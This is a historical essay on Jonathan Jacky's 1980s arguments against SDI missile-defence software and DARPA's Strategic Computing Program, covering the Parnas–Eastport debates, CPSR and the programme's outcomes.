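# Jonathan Jacky's 1980s critique of military AI and missile-defence software

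## Who was Jonathan Jacky, and what were the two military programmes?

Jonathan Jacky is a programmer and author who worked at the University of Washington in Seattle and wrote control software for a radiation therapy machine there. In the mid-1980s Jacky argued publicly against two American military programmes that depended on software nobody had yet written. One was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed "Star Wars", a plan to develop defences against nuclear missiles that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. The other was the Strategic Computing Program, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that funded much of early American computer science, began the same year to develop machine intelligence and demonstrate it in military systems.

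Both programmes had better-known critics than Jacky. The best-known critic of SDI was David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned from one of its advisory panels in 1985, and people who remember the argument tend to remember it as his. Jacky wrote separately, mostly to explain the issues, and objected to intelligent weapons in general as well as missile defence.

### The writings

On a personal web page Jacky puts this work at the very end of a long row of old projects. Before it come the therapy machine, a review article on safety-critical systems (those whose failure can injure or kill people), a book on a mathematical language for specifying programs, and courses on Python. The purpose of the 1980s articles, in Jacky's words, was "to explain -- and argue against" proposals to develop artificial intelligence for weapons. The main texts, with one network posting from the same years, are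 these:

- June 1985: "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute", *The Atlantic*. Magazine journalism for non-specialists, on why computing would be a serious problem for SDI.
- Fall 1985: "Debate on Computing Requirements of Star Wars", *The CPSR Newsletter*. A report of a debate at MIT among four computer scientists.
- 23 June 1986: "A medical risk of computers (overdose during radiation therapy)", in RISKS Forum's *RISKS-3.11* (1986). A network posting, sent to an electronic digest about computer failures that Peter Neumann moderated.
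- 1987: "The Strategic Computing Program", in *Computers in Battle: Will They Work*, a collection that David Bellin and Gary Chapman edited. A book chapter of 38 pages, plus notes.

Jacky also sent the RISKS Forum digest "questions and concerns" about a *US News* article on "smart" weapons, and Neumann ran them in another issue.

*Against artificial intelligence in weapons* is Jacky's short guide to the three longer pieces, last revised in 2023. In it, he says he believes the *Atlantic* article was the first in a popular publication to explain the software problem. He also accuses the Strategic Computing Program's advocates in the Defense Department of "blustering responses", and its defenders among computer scientists of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". These accusations are a reason not to read the chapter as a neutral history, although it contains a good deal of history,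 including an account of how DARPA helped to launch American computer science.

In a posting to a military newsgroup, *Re*, Jacky (1989) recommended *Computers in Battle* as the most comprehensive review available, but warned that it was "quite partisan" and might strike many readers there as too political. Jacky also disclosed having written one of the chapters, joking that it was "meticulously researched and beautifully written". The posting reproduces the table of contents, which shows what each critic covered. Eric Roberts and Steve Berlin wrote the chapter on SDI, Parnas wrote about the limits of confidence in weapons software, and Alan Borning, a colleague of Jacky's at the University of Washington, wrote about computer reliability and nuclear war. Jacky's chapter was about DARPA.

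### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan announced the idea in a televised address on 23 March 1983. Until then the United States had relied on deterring a Soviet attack by threatening a devastating reply. Reagan proposed to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by stopping the missiles themselves. The speech contained no design for doing this.

Scientists disagreed from the start about whether an effective missile defence was possible. In an account digitised by the Reagan Library (2025), a supporter of the programme recalls being encouraged when George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, concluded that recent technical advances could make a workable system possible. A month later, a panel of university scientists working for the Union of Concerned Scientists called an effective defence "unattainable". The historians Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital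 utopianism*, agree with the panel, writing that the programme took shape without the experts who would have recognised that its goal was infeasible.

*Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, published in *Physics Today*, reported that the administration proposed spending $26 billion over five years on research alone. Finn and DuPont wrote that estimates for a full system ranged from $400 billion to $800 billion, and put the actual cost at $22 billion over eight years.

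The study team that followed the speech, under the former NASA administrator James Fletcher, settled on a layered defence. A missile fired from the Soviet Union takes about half an hour to reach the United States. For the first three to five minutes its engines burn, making it hot, bright and easy to see. It is also most valuable to hit then, because all of its warheads are still on board. Over the next few minutes a small manoeuvring stage releases the warheads one by one, along with decoys. Warheads and decoys then coast through space for some twenty minutes, and in a vacuum a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy bomb. In the last minute or two the air strips away the decoys, but by then the warheads are almost at their targets. SDI's planners wanted weapons for each stage, many of them in orbit, so that each layer would attack whatever the previous one had missed.

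Layers are appealing because together they can stop nearly all warheads even if no single layer is very good. Suppose that each of three layers stops 80 per cent of the warheads that reach it. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, get through all three, which is 80 out of 10,000. But this calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently, and a fault in software that they share could weaken all of them at once.

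The planners called this shared software battle management. It would track missiles, assign weapons to them and coordinate the defence during an attack. Satellites would report hot spots on the ground, and the software would have to separate real launches from fires and sensor faults, compute a track for each missile, and choose which weapon should fire at which target, given where each orbiting weapon was at that moment. After each shot, it would have to check whether the target had been destroyed, then pass any surviving targets to the next layer of the defence. By then, a thousand or so missiles might have released many thousands of warheads and a much larger number of decoys. Meanwhile, the enemy would be trying to destroy the satellites and communication links. There would be only a few minutes to hit the missiles while they were under power, so people could do little more than give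 permission in advance.

How well the software had to work depended on what the defence was for, and the programme's supporters were not consistent about that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Two Roads to Security* (1985) distinguished SDI's "public face", a shield that would end the danger of nuclear war, from a fallback in which the same technology would protect missile sites, and called the switching between the two a "shell game". A defence of missile silos that let a third of the warheads through might still leave enough American missiles to deter an attack, but a defence of cities that let through even one per cent would fail by Reagan's own standard.

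The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran SDI, convened a panel on computing for battle management. Parnas left the panel in 1985 with eight short essays on why the software would not be trustworthy. Jacky's *Atlantic* article, also from 1985, addressed the same weakness for a general audience.

### The Strategic Computing Program

DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing*, is dated 28 October 1983, seven months after Reagan's speech. The similar names of the Strategic Computing Program and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) caused a good deal of confusion, but the programmes were separate. SDI had one mission, defence against nuclear missiles, and its own office. The Strategic Computing Program was a DARPA effort to build what the plan called a new generation of "machine intelligence technology", from chips to finished applications, for many military uses. Its three initial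 demonstrations were a vehicle that drove itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage a naval battle group, none of them a missile shield. It was also far cheaper than SDI. *Computing, research, and war*, an article in a computing journal, gives the initial figure as $600 million. According to the article, the military had paid for most American research in artificial intelligence since around 1960, but the programme was new because it tied that research to specific products, which the military had not done before the 1980s.

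Public debate still conflated the two programmes. In *Star Wars*, a piece for *Peace Magazine*, Rycroft (1985) noted the speed that missile defence would require, guessed that its computers would "probably" use artificial intelligence, and then turned to DARPA's $600 million. The guess was reasonable, but the system might have used conventional programs throughout, so an objection to artificial intelligence does not automatically count against SDI. Conventional programs would have had reliability problems of their own.

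### What "artificial intelligence" meant

In 1985 the phrase "artificial intelligence" covered quite different programs from the ones it covers now. Today's systems learn from enormous amounts of data, whereas the most prominent systems of the mid-1980s, called expert systems, used rules that people had written by hand. To build one, a programmer interviewed a specialist, often for months, and turned the answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A second piece of software then searched for rules whose conditions matched the case and chained their conclusions together. MYCIN, a well-known example from Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify bacterial infections and suggest antibiotics. One rule was roughly that if an organism has a certain shape, takes up a certain stain and grows in chains, there is fairly strong evidence that it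 is a streptococcus.

This could work well within a narrow field. Outside it, situations could arise that no specialist had thought of. Then either no rule matched or, worse, a rule meant for something else did. MYCIN's developers could at least predict roughly what a patient's test results would look like. Prediction is harder on a battlefield, because the opponent is actively looking for situations the rules don't cover.

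Computer vision, the other technology that mattered for weapons, was at an earlier stage. A program took a camera image as a grid of brightness values, joined the places where brightness changed sharply into edges, and compared the resulting outlines with stored descriptions of objects. A strong shadow makes an edge just as a kerb does, and programs that handled tidy indoor scenes often failed outdoors. The computing was also slow.

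Researchers knew these limits, but some still promised a great deal. Jacky recalls the "wide-eyed claims and predictions" of the period, and both the *Atlantic* article and the 1987 chapter report on them.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Much of the organised opposition among programmers came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), the group whose newsletter printed Jacky's debate report. It grew out of a mailing list for people worried about nuclear war, which Severo Ornstein and other researchers started in 1981 at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Ornstein had done early work on SAGE, the computerised American air-defence system. The group chose its name in the summer of 1982 and registered as a non-profit organisation in early 1983, before Reagan's speech. According to Finn and DuPont, whose history draws on the group's archives and interviews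 with its leading figures, it modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, in which doctors used their professional standing to campaign against nuclear weapons.

Members disagreed early on about whether to argue that military computing was wrong or only that it would not work. Lucy Suchman, one of the founders, led discussions on the question. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, favoured technical arguments, above all about the limits of computing, and that approach won out. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman criticised the Strategic Computing Program in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They wrote that artificial intelligence systems, like all others, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and concluded that nobody should use such systems for decisions with potentially devastating consequences.

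CPSR argued against SDI in the same way, telling the public that nobody could write trustworthy code that complex, that it could not be tested realistically, and that an unexpected form of attack might defeat the system anyway. Its rules limited it to education and barred it from lobbying for particular laws, so it worked through its newsletter, the press, a training packet for speakers and a slide show with sound that toured the country. It also circulated Parnas's papers, although he did not share all of its objections to military computing. By 1988–89 it had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members.

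The critics already opposed the arms race, so a sceptic could fairly discount their technical verdict as a conclusion they held before they had an argument for it. But the position did not help their careers, since the military dominated the funding of their field, and Finn and DuPont report that some members lost opportunities over their activism. The Strategic Computing Program had broad support among other computer scientists, including some at the same Xerox laboratory.

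As far as documents establish, Jacky was a writer and organiser in CPSR. Besides the newsletter report, the evidence includes a call for papers that Douglas Schuler posted in March 1987 for a one-day, CPSR-sponsored symposium in Seattle that July. The call, *Directions and Implications of Advanced Computing* (Schuler, 1987), lists Jacky as one of seven members of the programme committee, alongside Borning, the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson and Herb Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. Jacky and Schuler were the telephone contacts for further information. The suggested topics included "Practical Limits to the Automation of War". The organisers were questioning the work of AI researchers, and planned to sell them the proceedings at that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

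## Why did Jacky think missile-defence software could not be trusted?

The title of Jacky's June 1985 article in *The Atlantic*, "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute", states its conclusion. In the article, he reported on SDI and explained the unreliability of software in general. He also explained artificial intelligence, which SDI's planners were considering for battle management.

Jacky believed that no popular publication had explained the problem earlier, and the dates support him fairly well. *Science* apparently covered the software in April 1985, but it is a journal for scientists. Parnas resigned on 28 June, by which time a June magazine would normally have been on sale for weeks. Mohr (1985) reported the resignation in the *New York Times* in July, in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. *Scientific American* published *The Development of Software for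 Ballistic-Missile Defense* in December. An earlier newspaper article could still turn up.

The Fletcher study had raised the problem before Jacky did. It devoted a whole volume to battle management and warned against designing the sensors and weapons first and adding the software afterwards.

### Ten million lines

The Fletcher study expected a program of 6 to 10 million instructions, according to McCarthy (1985). A contributor to *"Star Wars": The Politics of Defense* (1986) cited estimates of 10 to 30 million lines. McCarthy, a Stanford professor and founder of artificial intelligence research, became the critics' most eminent opponent. In *Computing for SDI*, a July 1985 draft, he dismissed such figures as arbitrary because nobody had yet chosen the sensors or weapons. That objection is fair, but the true number could as easily have been higher than these estimates.

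An example that is not Jacky's shows how a program's size affects the number of errors in it. If the missile-defence program had 10 million lines and one error in every thousand, it would contain 10,000 errors. With one error in every 100,000 lines, it would still contain 100.

The number of errors in a program doesn't show how often it will fail, because an error has no effect until the program reaches the faulty line in the circumstances that trigger it. A hundred errors that each have a one-in-a-million chance of ruining a battle together have about a one-in-10,000 chance of ruining it, a risk most generals would accept. But a single error that occurs whenever the sensors detect more than 4,096 objects would ruin every large battle, and no small test would reveal it.

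### What Parnas added

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he had no general objection to weapons development. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years.

Parnas's first essay explains why software is less reliable than other engineering products. An engineer designing a bridge can rely on continuity. A slightly heavier load produces slightly more stress, so a few measurements also tell the engineer about the loads in between. Programs lack this continuity, and changing one digit of the input may make a program take another branch and do something unrelated. Computer hardware also has discrete states, but it consists largely of small units repeated many times, and engineers can test one unit exhaustively. Software has vastly more possible states and little repetition. Parnas did not expect better technology to remove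 this difference.

The second essay applies the point to SDI. The software would face targets and decoys whose behaviour nobody could know in advance, and would run on a network that the enemy was destroying. It would have to meet strict deadlines with an unpredictable workload. The makers of the sensors and weapons would also keep modifying them. Nobody could test the software realistically beforehand or repair it during the battle.

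Parnas thought the lack of repairs mattered a great deal, because military software becomes reliable through repairs made while it is in use. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. He also doubted that SDI could keep working after partial damage, because it met none of the conditions under which he had seen programs do so. In those cases, failures were rare, independent of one another and predictable from experience, and the computers had spare capacity and could miss a deadline without lasting harm.

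Most of the other essays discuss possible solutions, including better programming methods. Parnas had been trying these since 1977, when two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild an existing program using the best academic ideas. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. He found that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and that they worked best for people who had built something similar before, which nobody had done for SDI. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this.

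Jacky had two objections to artificial intelligence. First, researchers who wrote rule-based programs added a rule whenever the existing ones failed, until nobody could predict what the program would do. Second, the method depended on copying human experts, and nobody was an expert at telling warheads from decoys in space.

In the last essay, Parnas addressed colleagues who had told him they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He questioned whether this was honest, and also thought the Pentagon was bad at choosing research.

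### Could anyone test it?

A second illustration, again not Jacky's, shows how much testing a modest guarantee would need. Suppose the generals want 95 per cent confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1 per cent of battles. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. For that chance to fall to 5 per cent, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1, so the system has to pass 299 trials without a failure. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand with the same confidence, it would have to pass 2,995. Each trial must resemble a real attack, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever someone changes the program.

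SDI's supporters proposed testing the software with simulated attacks. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* argued that a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one, so every rehearsal is a genuine test of the software. McCarthy added that engineers could make the simulated battles more complex and stressful than a real attack.

Simulation is a good answer to part of the problem. Rycroft reported Fletcher's estimate that adequate testing would take fifty million debugging runs. At half an hour per run, one simulator would need about 2,850 years, but a thousand simulators would finish in under three. These runs would certainly catch an error that appeared at the 4,097th object. But they could miss a mistake shared by the program and the simulator, because engineers with the same beliefs about Soviet decoys would have written both, and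 even fifty million runs would not help much if those engineers had expected the wrong attack.

McCarthy's other evidence was the telephone network. He made the case in a letter dated 31 July 1985. His notes from a few days earlier list "Atlantic" beside Parnas and another critic, Herbert Lin, so he may have had Jacky's article in mind. AT&T's electronic switching program, he wrote, had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, against an estimated 4,500 for SDI. It had never been tested "in battle", and yet it worked well from the moment AT&T turned it on. (The earlier notes put the program's length at only about 10 million.)

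In *Statement on SDI* (1985), McCarthy argued more generally that no principle of computer science limits how many lines of correct code people can write. He was right, and this is a fair reply to Anthony Ralston, a computer scientist who had told *Science* that there was no prospect of anyone writing so many correct lines. But it does not answer Parnas, whose main claim was that nobody could know beforehand whether the program was good enough.

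The telephone comparison is weaker. In the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an electronic newsletter, Barry Shein of Boston University recalled a friend at Bell describing the network's failures in the 1970s. Callers who were cut off simply redialled, and had no way of knowing that 25,000 other calls had dropped too. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto thought the telephone system might well be more complex than SDI's battle management would ever be, but pointed out that it had run for many years before software played a significant part in it. Its engineers could watch new programs handle ordinary calls every day and correct them, whereas SDI's software would first face real traffic during an attack by an enemy who was trying to break it.

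### What a proof can show

McCarthy's letter also appealed to the field of proving programs correct, which he had helped to create. The programmer writes a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it for every permitted input. A computer can check each step of the proof. This is a serious reply to Parnas's point about the enormous number of states, because each test covers only one case.

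Parnas answered that the proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines. Researchers have since proved much longer programs correct, so this objection is out of date. He also knew of no way to prove that a program would keep working after unknown parts of its hardware had failed. His best objection was that the specification itself might be wrong.

A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification's assumptions about the enemy are correct. The physicist Richard Garwin gave a good example, though not in these terms, during a debate at Stanford in December 1985. An attacker usually tries to make decoys look like warheads, but Garwin suggested that the Soviets could also make warheads look like decoys. Suppose the specification requires the program to ignore anything that behaves like a light balloon, and a proof establishes that it always does.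 If the Soviets put warheads inside balloons, the program would ignore those too, and the proof would still be valid.

McCarthy saw part of the problem. He wrote in his July draft that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons, and that verification would need a model of the battle. But the verification would then depend on someone getting that model right.

### The Eastport group's design

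The most serious reply came from the Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left. It met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 and published its conclusions that December in *Summer Study 1985*. The group found that the computing and battle management software were within the reach of technologies "that could be developed within the next several years".

The panel conceded much of Parnas's case, although journalists could easily present its position as a flat contradiction of his. It accepted that software of this size would contain errors and that a full-scale test was impossible short of war. It did not expect program proofs, artificial intelligence or automatic programming to be enough. It judged that the contractors' designs it had seen would probably fail, because they needed excessively sophisticated software and nobody could test them adequately. The contractors had treated battle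 management as less than 5 per cent of the cost, to be added quickly at the end.

The panel wanted to change the design to make the software easier to build. In the Fletcher study's model, every weapon had all the relevant information about the battle, including a file of every object in flight. Systems built around such a central store are sensitive to software errors. The panel preferred to organise the satellites into local "battle groups", whose membership would change as the satellites orbited. Each group would handle its own part of the battle, send summaries to the central command and receive general orders. Two satellites would sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the panel found that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent in such cases, and was willing to give up much of that gain.

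In return, tests of a few satellites might show how the whole system would perform. The panel compared this with the United States' existing nuclear missiles, which had never been tested in a full-scale attack either. But if one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly the same proportion in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's.

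The panel also had a more modest goal than Reagan. It did not expect the early deployments to be nearly perfect, but hoped that by 2000–2010 a defence could leave Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would succeed. Such a defence can tolerate many errors. Parnas judged the software against a literal reading of Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, so he and his former colleagues were partly answering different questions.

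Parnas said that his criticisms also applied to decentralised software, according to *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, a press report on a Senate hearing. Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, and Danny Cohen, a member of the Eastport panel, vigorously disputed this.

### The debates at MIT and Stanford

Cohen and Parnas also debated at MIT in the autumn of 1985, and Jacky reported on the event for *The CPSR Newsletter*. The national press covered the debate too, but Jacky's report included more of what the speakers said and how the audience responded. CPSR's Boston chapter filmed it, and Kevin Bowyer, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, later summarised the positions in a review of the video.

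Parnas argued that SDI would leave the United States in a weaker position, and that it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that nobody can write software for a system whose specifications cannot be known in advance. On the other side, Charles Seitz, who invented the Cosmic Cube parallel computer and served on the Eastport panel, said that feasibility depended heavily on the design, and outlined a hierarchical one. Cohen rebutted some of Parnas's essays and suggested that the software's size might be made an advantage.

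Weizenbaum's version seems too strong, because programmers often write software for situations they cannot fully specify and then improve it when it goes wrong. This objection does not apply to Parnas's version, because there would be no chance to improve SDI's software after it failed.

James Ionson, SDI's director of science and technology, predicted at a forum on 21 October that the system had an 85 per cent chance of being able to stop all but one Soviet missile, according to The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. If the Soviets launched a thousand missiles, each with the same independent chance of getting through, the defence would have to stop each one about 99.93 per cent of the time to meet that prediction. Demonstrating that rate would take thousands of realistic trials.

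Parnas faced another member of his old panel, Richard Lipton of Princeton, at Stanford on 19 December. Dave Caulkins of CPSR described the evening in the Arms-Discussion Digest and warned that his account might be biased. Lipton, a former student of Parnas, agreed that the Fletcher study's battle management system probably could not work, and proposed having none. Each orbiting platform would carry its own sensors, weapons and computers, and would treat messages from the others only as advice. Different companies, or even the KGB, could write the software for different platforms. Engineers could then test each platform separately.

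Parnas replied that a collection of platforms is still a system, and that the problem was hard enough to require all the information the platforms could share. He also disputed the assumption that the layers of the defence would fail independently. If one unexpected decoy cut the effectiveness of each of three layers from 80 to 50 per cent, the number of warheads getting through would rise from 80 in 10,000 to 1,250. Using different programmers might not prevent this, since they might all have read the same intelligence reports about Soviet decoys.

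Lipton pointed to the American banking system, which nobody had ever tested as a whole and which worked reasonably well. Parnas responded with a story about a fraudulent $38,000 cheque that carried one bank's name and another's magnetic code. It went back and forth between the two banks until the money was long gone. Lipton replied that the banking system hadn't collapsed. This is a good answer for a defence that only has to make an attack uncertain, but a defence of cities can't absorb losses the way a banking system can.

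Parnas also explained why an untrustworthy defence could be worse than none. Americans would not trust it, so they would keep their offensive weapons. The Soviets would have to assume it might work, and their response would make the United States less safe.

### From SDI to Golden Dome

The United States never built the system, so nobody found out whether the software would have worked. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping limited attacks, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI organisation and turned mainly to ground-based defences. These changes do not prove the software critics right, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and the space weapons were not ready either.

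In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence, later named Golden Dome. Like SDI, the plan includes interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch. In May 2025 Trump said the system would cost $175 billion and be working in about three years. Its engineers have far faster computers than SDI's did, so they can simulate many more battles. But flight tests usually involve one or two interceptors and a single target, all launched by the same side.

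The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* argues, much as Parnas did, that software becomes reliable only when people use it in earnest and correct the errors that emerge, and that even a slight change in conditions can bring out new ones. Some missile defences get this experience. Israel's Iron Dome, which inspired the American project's original name, has faced thousands of real rockets, and its engineers could improve it between attacks, but a defence against a large nuclear attack would probably be used only once.

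Updates are also much quicker than they were in the 1980s. In 2024 the Navy updated its Aegis combat system's software while a ship was at sea. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* cites this as an example of why the Pentagon needs to test changes quickly. Fast updates would help Golden Dome's programmers respond to a new Soviet-style decoy, if they learned of it in time. But each update would produce a program that nobody had tried in a real battle, and by late 2026 there had still been no realistic full-scale trials.

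## Why did Jacky oppose building artificial intelligence into weapons?

Jacky objected on technical grounds, because he doubted that the programs DARPA wanted could handle battlefield conditions, and on political grounds, because he disliked how the effort was affecting computer science. His summary of the 1987 chapter is mostly about the political objection. His technical doubts are clearest in a network posting from March 1987.

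### What DARPA wanted to build

DARPA justified the Strategic Computing Program with a story about a radar. In a recent war, one side had a computer-controlled radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side owned the same model and invented a trick in which four aircraft approached together, then split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. The solution was simple, but the troops could not program it themselves. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write a correction and fly it out, which took several days.

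DARPA concluded that the military needed computers that could adapt. It argued that people could change an expert system's rules quickly and that the system could explain its decisions. This might have shortened the repair, but somebody would still have had to notice the trick and think of the new rule, and by then the first four aircraft would have got through.

Each of the armed services got a demonstration project. The Army's was a vehicle that would drive itself up to 50 kilometres across country, at up to 60 km/h, and report on what it found. DARPA estimated that its navigation software would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second. Expert systems of the time had 2,000 rules on average and applied 50 to 100 a second.

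Vision was even further behind. One university's experimental cart needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it rolled down a corridor. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so the computer would have to be 15,000 times faster to handle the corridor at that speed, and open country is much harder to interpret. DARPA also wanted the vehicle's computers to fit into 15 cubic feet (about 0.4 cubic metres) and use less than a kilowatt.

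The Air Force's project, the pilot's associate, would help overloaded fighter pilots. It would watch for malfunctions, suggest tactics and obey spoken commands in a cockpit as loud as 115 decibels. Monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone might take several thousand rules. The Navy's battle management system, for an aircraft carrier and its escorts, would need about 20,000 rules. It would estimate the enemy's intentions, propose plans, simulate their possible outcomes and explain its recommendations, but the commander would choose among the plans.

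Under DARPA's schedule, vision programs would recognise crude objects in simple terrain by 1986 and obstacles in complex terrain by 1990, and by 1992 they would carry out reconnaissance while the scene changed. Speech recognition would go from 100 words to 10,000 over the same period. Of the $600 million for the first five years, DARPA planned to spend $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986.

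None of the three projects was a weapon that picked its own targets. But DARPA listed "weapons delivery" among the possible jobs for a self-driving vehicle, and in its introduction it anticipated fully autonomous vehicles carrying out attack missions by land, sea and air.

### The quarrel over DARPA's money

The 1987 chapter attacked what DARPA had become. In Jacky's summary, a "formerly benevolent sponsor of generic research became militant and politicized".

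Jacky was right that DARPA had changed. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how the directors of DARPA's computing office in the 1960s looked for work that would benefit the country, and the military along with it. By 1983 DARPA was promising a product to each service. But "benevolent" is generous for the earlier period. In the 1970s, under its director George Heilmeier, DARPA had already insisted on military usefulness and cut back its speech research. Computer science had also historically received only about 10 per cent of DARPA's budget, according to *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), a review by the AI researcher Mark Stefik. Most of the money went to ordnance and aerospace.

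Jacky's charge that academics made excuses for the programme is harder to judge, because it concerns their motives. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman (2002) give it some support in *Strategic Computing*, a book that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to develop general technology and did not think anyone could schedule discoveries. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on military applications because Congress would not pay for the programme without them. Cooper also warned Congress about a rival Japanese computing project, and later admitted using this argument "unabashedly" although he thought the Japanese were far behind.

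Clinton Kelly, who helped define the three applications, asked experienced vision researchers what the land vehicle could achieve and when. He found their answers too cautious and, in his words, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised.

According to Roland and Shiman, computer scientists welcomed the money but doubted the promises, and seemed to regard the exaggeration as DARPA's problem. One participant at a 1985 conference said the programme was already a success, saying "We've got the money."

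That is cynical, but not quite the same as making excuses for weapons. Some researchers sincerely expected general technology to be the main result, as Kahn did. Others may not have thought about it much. *Computing, research, and war*, by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, found that computer science courses rarely mentioned the field's dependence on the military. The researchers started an undergraduate course on the subject in 1987, and one student admitted to not having realised how much advancing technology mattered to the military.

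Jacky (1989) conceded in *Computer enhancements of warfare* that *Computers in Battle* was partisan too, but pointed out that its references included very technical articles and partisan writing by people with other opinions.

### Could the machines handle surprises?

Jacky's technical objection does not depend on any of this. If the software had worked perfectly, he would have had more reason to worry about where DARPA was taking computer science.

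Ornstein, Smith and Suchman of CPSR made the technical case at length in an assessment that Computers and People (1985) reprinted. They questioned only automated decisions in critical situations, not the power of AI or military projects as such. By their account, DARPA reasoned that faster battles require computers, but that people must deal with surprises because existing computers cannot. Since people cannot keep up either, DARPA concluded that the military needs better computers. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought there might be no reliable way for either computers or people to make such decisions.

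They pointed to the American missile-warning system, which had raised false alarms because of a moonrise, a flock of geese and a failing chip. Once, an operator put a training tape on the wrong drive, and the system treated the simulated attack as real. So far, people with common sense had always had time to step in. Expert systems had no common sense, and the authors doubted that anyone could write it down as rules. Someone who gives a friend directions doesn't explain what to do about fallen trees or flat tyres, because the friend will handle them with knowledge that neither could have listed beforehand.

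This argument is strong for nuclear weapons and missile defence, where DARPA itself expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. It is much weaker for the pilot's associate and the naval system, because a person would see the advice these systems gave and could ignore it.

At a Senate hearing on missile defence in April 1984, Senator Joseph Biden asked Cooper, DARPA's director, what would happen if the president made a mistake. Cooper replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden told him that this answer had convinced him that he didn't want Cooper running the programme. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper privately didn't believe that SDI could work. Jacky may have had remarks like Cooper's in mind when he complained of bluster from the Defense Department.

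Two members of the Defense Science Board panel that endorsed the programme in 1984 had similar doubts and dissented. They were Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, who ran MITRE, a defence engineering company. Brooks thought the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable" and feared it would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not yet ready to be solved. Everett thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed computing power.

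Stefik disagreed with the critics. In *Strategic computing at DARPA*, he found the programme ambitious, perhaps overscheduled and not always well defined, "but basically sound".

### What the programme achieved

The land vehicle came closest to proving the critics right. The contractor, Martin Marietta, tested its eight-ton machine on a road near Denver. The software could distinguish tarmac from dirt, but heavy vehicles kept tracking dirt onto the tarmac. In autumn, the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface and interfered with the cameras. Tree shadows and asphalt patches also caused trouble. Under some conditions, one program calculated that the road folded back underneath itself. Its replacement treated the ground as flat, so it failed on hills.

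Martin Marietta still met its target for 1987. That November the vehicle reached 20 km/h on the road and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h. Earlier that year, in the summer, a team from Hughes had got it to drive across open country and avoid gullies and bushes. But Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who reviewed the project, complained that Martin Marietta was "shopping" for existing techniques to get through its demonstrations. The Army had also shown little interest, and one officer pointed out that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA dropped the later targets and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988.

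The pilot's associate did better in the laboratory. In a March 1988 simulation, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to get through a 30-minute flight. DARPA expected faster computers to fix that, and computers did get faster. But enemy pilots are less predictable than a stuck valve, and Good Science Project reports that the software could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict the positions they would lead to. It never entered service.

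The naval system succeeded. At Pearl Harbor the Navy set up a test room that received the same live data as the fleet's headquarters, and officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. By 1987 the system could do in 90 minutes work that had taken the staff 15 hours. The part in use monitored the readiness of the Navy's own ships and helped assign them to missions, so no enemy was trying to mislead it. Speech recognition also kept to DARPA's timetable. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon program recognised continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and 95 per cent accuracy.

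A shortage of money was part of the trouble. According to Roland and Shiman, the programme spent $68 million in fiscal 1985 instead of the planned $95 million, and its usable budget for 1986 was $104 million instead of $150 million. Some insiders blamed the cuts for the programme's failure to achieve more. The cuts certainly delayed the faster computers that the vehicle needed, although the glittering pebbles would have been a problem on any budget.

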